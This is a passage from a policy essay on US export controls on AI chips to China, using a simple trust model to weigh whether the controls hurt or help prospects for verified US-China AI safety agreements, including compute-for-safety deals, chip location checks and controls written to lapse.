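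The same post compares the controls with efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which have gone on alongside cooperation on reactor safety and waste. The comparison is slightly too favorable to the controls, because most countries without nuclear weapons signed a treaty accepting that position and got promises in return, while China has accepted nothing of the kind. The post suggests a compromise in which Washington would ban chip sales but let Chinese companies rent plenty of compute under some monitoring. It predicts that Beijing or Chinese companies would find this condescending, but argues that it would be better than the policy of the time. The November rule went in nearly the opposite direction.

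Siddiqui and colleagues say one obstacle to cooperation is that the United States and China are each trying to control what the other needs for AI, and they name the export controls as the most notable example. They still think cooperation is possible, because the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent accidental nuclear detonations in the middle of the Cold War.

The Cold War is an even closer precedent, and it shows that an embargo on technology does not rule out verified limits between rivals. From about 1950, the United States and its allies used a joint system of export controls, known as CoCom, to keep advanced technology, including computers, from the Soviet bloc. CoCom was still in force when Washington and Moscow limited their strategic missiles in 1972 and agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles under on-site inspection.

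The precedent has a weakness, though. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about as many missiles as the United States, so the treaties limited two roughly equal arsenals, and CoCom had little effect on how many missiles either side could build. The chip controls restrict computing power, which an AI agreement would also have to limit. A Chinese official could fairly ask whether a cap on compute was meant to keep both countries safe or to make China's shortage permanent.

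Siddiqui and colleagues also tried to measure common ground by coding 44 American and Chinese documents, from government rules to company reports, for the risks and remedies each one discussed. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on the need for reliable systems and for telling users how systems work. The finding deserves some caution because the documents date from April 2024 or earlier, about two thirds are Chinese, and the researchers relied on discussion among themselves rather than a formal check that different readers would code a passage the same way. Agreement that chatbots should be reliable also doesn't show that the two countries would agree to stop training a model.

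George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, suggested in Shenzhen that the two governments might begin with easy subjects such as farm trade, because results there "can also build more mutual trust". Kydd's model gives reason for caution. Either type of government would buy soybeans, so the other side would learn little from the purchases about how that government would behave in an agreement on AI.

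### Why surviving talks prove little about limits

The record from 2023 to 2026 is fairly clear that China has kept talking about AI risk under the controls, sometimes within days of a new rule, and has not publicly broken off AI talks because of them. The controls therefore do not make dialogue impossible.

Talks are a poor guide to whether a real agreement is possible, however, because they need hardly any trust. If the other side turns out to be insincere, a government that sent a delegation to Geneva loses a few days of its officials' time, while one that stopped a training run could lose much more. In the trust model, the minimum trust needed might be 5% for talks and 50% for a pause. A fall in trust from 60% to 33% would then make a pause impossible without ending any talks. Nobody could tell that this had happened until one government proposed a pause, and neither has. Beijing and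 Washington have not tried verified limits on AI of any kind, so there is no record of success or failure from which to judge the controls' effect on such agreements.

An outsider can infer the most from the content of the talks. After two and a half years, the two governments have only a statement about nuclear weapons, an incident channel with no published rules, and an American account of an understanding on military AI. The United States has contributed to this lack of progress for reasons unrelated to chips. Trump was still reluctant to accept guardrails in September 2026, and his administration has not put binding limits on American developers. Even without the controls, Beijing would have had no firm American offer to accept.

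### The loss under each type of Beijing

The worked example put the cooperation lost at 0 against a racing Beijing, 3 against a conditional one and 5 against a sincere one. Kydd's model implies a different pattern. A sincere Beijing gains little from racing, even against a rival who races, because it fears catastrophe so much. Suppose it values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 4, a race between both countries at 2 and restraint by China alone at 1. Its minimum trust is then only about 14%. The controls would anger it, but it would probably still sign an agreement because it fears the alternative more. It might also restrain its own companies somewhat without any agreement. The controls would therefore lose less cooperation from a sincere Beijing than critics tend to assume, though the loss could include a good deal of informal help, such as sharing what its testers find in dangerous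 models.

Cooperation is easier to damage with a conditional Beijing than with a sincere one. A conditional Beijing's willingness to cooperate depends on what it thinks Washington will do, so evidence of American hostility directly reduces that willingness. If the loss were 4 with a conditional Beijing and 2 with a sincere one, and the example's other numbers stayed the same, the controls would come out at −3 in both cases and still fail the no-regret test.

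The losses may have been smaller than these. Washington had already been restricting Huawei for three years by 2022. If Beijing's trust was by then below the minimum needed for cooperation, the controls did little further damage. The losses would also have been small if its trust was well above that minimum, but Xi's speeches make that hard to believe.

If Beijing is racing to build advanced AI, the controls do almost no damage to cooperation, as the example assumed. Such a government would never have kept to a pause, and it would keep attending talks because they take little effort and might delay the next restriction. The controls could still disrupt a channel for handling AI incidents, which would be useful to the United States whatever Beijing intends. Even a racing government wants to avoid a war that starts because an AI system accidentally attacks a power grid and the two governments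 fail to talk. A grievance has already led China to suspend one set of talks on preventing catastrophe. If it suspended the incident channel over chips, the controls would have harmed the United States even in the case most favorable to them.

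## Using the controls to win concessions from China

Supporters of the controls argue that they can help win China's cooperation rather than lose it. China will accept verified limits on AI only if it gains something in return, they say, and Washington can offer relief from the controls. Beijing also has little reason to agree to a pause while it expects to win the race. A shortage of compute makes it expect to lose, so an agreement becomes more attractive. On this view, a president who lifted the controls as a gesture before talks began would give away his best offer.

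The argument holds only if Beijing wants relief from the controls, Washington can promise that relief and keep the promise, and the two governments exchange it for safety commitments instead of trade concessions.

### How relief could make up for distrust

The trust model can show how this would work. In the earlier example, a conditional Beijing needed at least 50% trust in Washington before it would restrain itself. Keep its payoffs (10 for mutual restraint, 6 for racing alone, 4 if both race, 0 for restraint alone), and suppose the controls cost Beijing c points while they are in force and Washington lifts them only if both sides keep the agreement. If p is Beijing's trust, it does better by restraint when

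10p − c(1 − p) ≥ 6p + 4(1 − p) − c, which simplifies to p ≥ 4/(8 + c).

| Value to Beijing of lifting the controls (c) | Minimum trust needed for an agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 8 | 25% |

If Washington keeps the controls whatever Beijing does, their cost cancels out and the minimum stays at 50%. In this model, only an offer to lift the controls makes Beijing more willing to sign.

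The offer also has to make up for the trust lost because of the controls. In one of the earlier cases, the controls lowered Beijing's trust from 60% to 33%, and relief would have to be worth 4 points to restore an agreement that had been possible without them. In another case, trust started at 40%, too low for an agreement, and fell to 31%. Relief worth 5 points or more would then produce an agreement that was not possible otherwise.

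Relief might even persuade a Beijing that prefers to race and would never restrain itself out of trust alone. Suppose Beijing valued racing against a restrained United States at 14 and everything else as before. It would sign if c were at least 4/p, which is 4 points if it was sure Washington would restrain itself and 8 points if it thought the chance was even. This is the strongest point in favor of the leverage argument, but it depends on inspectors catching cheating quickly, because otherwise Beijing would take the chips and use them to race.

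### How much Beijing wants relief

Chinese companies want American chips. By late October 2026, a server with eight H200s sold in China for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly triple the price a year earlier, according to Sen's *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens*. Chinese firms have also ordered about 6 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker chip that complies with the export rules, for about $70 billion. The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips* reports that they expect to receive only tens of thousands of these within four months because Nvidia cannot make enough.

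China's government is less keen on H200s than its companies are. It has let several large internet companies import only about 10,000 each. Washington has licensed perhaps 100,000 for each company, but Beijing requires that most of these stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers at $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, before the company halted shipments. Offering more H200s would probably gain Washington little, since Beijing already keeps most of the licensed chips out of the mainland.

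Beijing objected much more strongly to the remote-access rule. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) that export controls upset Beijing "practically more than anything else right now other than maybe Taiwan". Protesting takes little effort, and Beijing objects to most new rules. But it has an obvious reason to want rented chips, because Chinese developers get the compute while the mainland market stays open for Huawei. The condition that H200s stay abroad has the same effect.

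Relief would also have opponents inside China, since Chinese chipmakers profit from the shortage and would presumably lobby against ending it. The day after BIS announced the rule, shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%, while shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6%.

Beijing would probably value relief on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment most, because Chinese industry is short of both. That relief would also be the riskiest for Washington to offer, since it could not take back the machines or what Chinese engineers had learned from them. Rented compute is easier to offer because a data centre can cut off a customer within a day if an agreement breaks down. The November 2026 rule has therefore given Washington a concession to offer that Beijing seems to want and that Washington could later withdraw.

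### What Washington has received so far

American officials have already bargained with the controls, but they got minerals and a calmer trade relationship in return. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and some superhard materials to the United States in retaliation for that month's chip rules. In April 2025 it put controls on seven rare-earth elements after Trump announced his tariffs, and in October it widened them and added some industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology. Trump and Xi then agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, and in November Beijing suspended the minerals ban and its latest rare-earth controls for a year.

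The Business Times describes a tacit understanding behind the truce, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting minerals. China had imposed its gallium ban in response to chip controls. To that extent, Washington promised restraint on new chip rules to undo the damage from old ones, and ended up about where it had started.

The same bargaining seems to have slowed enforcement. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, officials were already using the controls to protect the trade relationship.

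In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the trade truce would continue until 10 January 2027. At about the same time, he discussed the channel for AI incidents with the Chinese leadership. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) treats the AI discussions as separate from trade. Neither government has publicly offered to exchange concessions on chips for a safety commitment.

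A safety exchange would also be harder to police than the trade deal, because a training run inside a data centre is much easier to hide than soybeans or magnets, which customs officers can count. Even under the trade deal, American officials have repeatedly complained that rare-earth magnets arrive more slowly than they expected. Bessent said in September that China was keeping its pledge to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm products.

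### The cost of Chinese retaliation

On 9 November 2026 China extended the pause on its newer rare-earth controls to 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A week later it threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule, but on 24 November it extended the expiring suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January.

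In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, of a research academy under China's Commerce Ministry, called the extension a sign of goodwill and flexibility. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out that Beijing had only prolonged a pause. Its licensing requirements remain, and it never suspended the ban on exports to American military users. The rest of the ban will return automatically in late January unless Beijing acts. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20% on China.

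China's paused ban on mineral exports to the United States could do a lot of damage. *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites American government estimates that China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony. Chip factories and weapons makers use these materials. Beijing's mineral controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war, so both countries have leverage.

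Even a threat that Beijing never carries out costs companies money. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) argues that short extensions leave firms uncertain, and that firms rarely undo supply-chain changes when tensions ease. It cites research finding that American firms affected by the 2018–19 tariffs took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier. The tariffs are only a rough guide to a minerals ban, because furniture makers are easier to replace than gallium suppliers.

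Retaliation belongs in all three columns of the worked example, because Beijing could retaliate over chips whether it is racing, conditional or sincere. On the supporter's more favourable numbers, the controls scored 0 against a sincere Beijing, so subtracting even half a point for retaliation would make them fail the no-regret test on her numbers too. The harm from retaliation may shrink over time. China's restrictions encourage other countries to open mines and refineries, much as American controls encourage China to make chips, and Trump was promoting minerals deals with India, Australia and Japan in November.

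### Whether Washington could keep a promise of relief

Beijing has good reason to doubt any American promise about chips. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China and then allowed them within three months, later allowed sales of the much stronger H200, and in November 2026 closed off remote access.

Observers in both countries attributed the rule to American politics. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, said the Huang controversy had driven it, according to Voice of America's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, the Shanghai academic Chen Hong blamed "domestic political pressure and departmental power struggles". If Chinese officials believe this, they cannot expect restraint on AI to protect China from the next American scandal. Alicia Garcia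 Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Trump was "Xi's best option", but Trump has only two years left in office.

Congress may soon limit what any president can offer. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the defence bill includes three of the chip bills, among them the AI Overwatch Act. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker of the House on 3 January, wants to keep them in the final text. If the AI Overwatch Act passes with its permanent ban, a president who reached a safety agreement with Xi would have to ask Congress to repeal the ban before he could keep his side of the agreement.

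Past cases also give China reason to doubt that the United States would lift the controls in return for concessions. In 2018 the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, to which China was a party, and reimposed sanctions, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, a 1974 American law, denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. Congress kept applying it to Russia until 2012, about two decades after Russians had become free to leave.

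In the trust model, an unreliable promise reduces the value of relief. If Beijing sees an even chance that Washington would lift the controls, the 4 points needed to restore an agreement become 8. A supporter can reply that a president constrained by Congress has a stronger bargaining position, because he can truthfully say that only a verified agreement would change the law. That helps only if Congress has said what it would accept, and none of the current bills is known to do so.

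### Whether the United States lacks leverage or trust

Critics of the bargaining argument reply that Washington already has plenty of leverage over China through tariffs, its consumer market, its financial system and its allies. They argue that trust is scarce and that the controls use it up. They also point out that neither Biden nor Trump imposed controls to win a pause. In the model, a control without an offer of relief lowers Beijing's trust and gives it no reason to sign.

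Lifting the controls would probably restore some of the trust between the United States and China, whose relations have recovered from much worse. Their armies fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s, and in 2000 Congress voted to give China permanent normal trade relations. Supporters of the controls argue that the chip restrictions in place since 2022 have already done the diplomatic damage, and that lifting them now would give up the US lead without winning back Beijing's trust. They are partly right, since trust would not return to its earlier level. If Washington does lift the controls, it would do better to get something in return, which requires an offer it has not yet made.

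Chatham House, a British think tank, raises a different objection in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). It argues that chips are a weakening chokepoint because smugglers evade the controls, developers find ways to use less compute, and the benefits of AI depend increasingly on how widely people use it. It criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating chips as a prize to restrict or bargain away, and says that erratic American policy makes it hard for allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to plan. It would rather have allies jointly set compute thresholds, control access to finished models and check who uses the cloud.

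Chatham House's best evidence is that DeepSeek built a highly competitive model despite the controls, but it concedes that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute. That limit can make Beijing want relief even if its best companies cope without it. If the controls are losing value as China's own chips improve, Washington has a reason to use them in a negotiation soon, while Beijing would still make concessions for relief. Chatham House doesn't consider trading relief for safety commitments, which would be harder to dismiss than selling it for tariff revenue.

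Computer simulations cannot settle the dispute. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui et al., 2026) tests how well language models predict the effects of government policies, using the October 2022 chip controls as its running example. In some versions, AI agents play the affected companies and governments and propose deals to each other. These agents predicted who would gain or lose no better than a single model fine-tuned on the historical record. The benchmark scores predictions of whether a measure passed, whom it affected and whether it helped or harmed them, but not the chains of events that the agents describe. There is also no past exchange of chips for AI safety to compare with a simulated one. A simulation in which Beijing accepts such an offer is therefore very weak evidence that it would.

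### Compute in return for safety commitments

The most direct design would let Chinese developers use American chips if they accepted limits on how they used them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a far-reaching version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues suggest rewarding countries that join with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and they keep export controls for enforcement. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the compute that the ban would allow, so the reward would mostly be chips for running existing models.

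A smaller version could use the licences that the November rule already requires. BIS could let a Chinese company rent more than the threshold of 750 H100s if it published a safety policy, let outside experts test its strongest models and trained them only in data centres that shared their records. Such conditions would suit rented chips better than exported ones because the operator already records how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much power. Ansari (2026) rates such records as usable now in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work.

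Verifying limits on chips inside China would be much harder. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. A meter inside each chip that counted its operations would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely enough, and by then China may no longer need American chips.

Under the smaller version, Beijing would have to trust that Washington would not cut off Chinese developers after the next scandal, and that nobody would copy their models from a foreign data centre. Washington would have to trust the operator's records, and the Megaspeed case shows why it might not. If Beijing is racing, the earlier estimate implies that restoring half of China's rented compute would shorten the US lead by about a month, though American officials could stop further losses by ending access. If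 Beijing is conditional or sincere, the United States would gain inspections and some evidence of which type Beijing is. The possible loss of a month means the design narrowly fails the no-regret standard, though a government might reasonably accept that.

### Checking where chips are

American officials could use location checks to find out whether a chip was still in the country they had licensed it for. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that only it can sign. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away.

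The technical obstacles to tracking chips look smaller than the industry has claimed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, that they could do the tracking. The Standard reported that Nvidia has since said it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking technology.

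The Chip Security Act may be weaker than its supporters hope. The Commerce Department could choose audits or company declarations instead of signals from the chip, and would have up to a year to impose any of them. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the House committee's text requires only that audits be "periodic". A smuggler who knew when the auditors were coming could arrange for the right number of chips to be there.

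Location checks on chips in Malaysia or Singapore come close to being a no-regret measure. If Beijing is racing, they would protect the American lead, since smuggling supplies a good deal of the compute inside China. If Beijing is conditional or sincere, it could hardly complain in public about losing smuggled chips. The checks would also start the register of chips that a verified agreement would need. But they don't show who is using a chip, so they wouldn't prevent remote access.

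For chips inside China, Beijing would have to trust that the tracking could not also spy on users or switch the chips off. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied there were any. An agreement would probably need tracking that both governments could inspect, and Huawei's chips would need it too. Washington would then have to trust Beijing to declare every chip that Chinese factories made.

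### Controls written to lapse

Congress or BIS could also write conditions for ending the controls into the rules. A clause might raise the limit on rented compute once inspectors confirmed that both countries were keeping to a cap on training. It might then allow exports of finished chips a year later, and exports of memory and chipmaking equipment last. If inspectors reported a violation, the old limits would return.

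If Beijing is set on racing, the United States would lose almost nothing by adding a clause that ends the controls once certain conditions are met, because Beijing would never meet them. If Beijing's restraint is conditional, it would learn from the clause what it had to do to get relief, and controls that end once the danger is under control look less like an attempt to keep China down. If Beijing is sincere, it might restrain itself anyway, but the clause would still give it more reason to leave some of its chip demand to foreign suppliers. Adding the clause to the existing controls therefore looks like a no-regret measure, even though the controls themselves are not.

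Beijing's trust in a promise to lift the controls would depend heavily on who decides whether China has met the conditions. If the president decides, Beijing has to trust that he won't refuse for an unrelated reason, and a hostile administration could adopt the clause without intending to honour it. Beijing would find the promise more believable if an international body made the decision and the controls expired unless Congress voted to renew them, but Washington would then have to trust that body's inspectors. Senators would be reluctant to accept either arrangement, and the revised AI Overwatch Act would instead impose a permanent ban.
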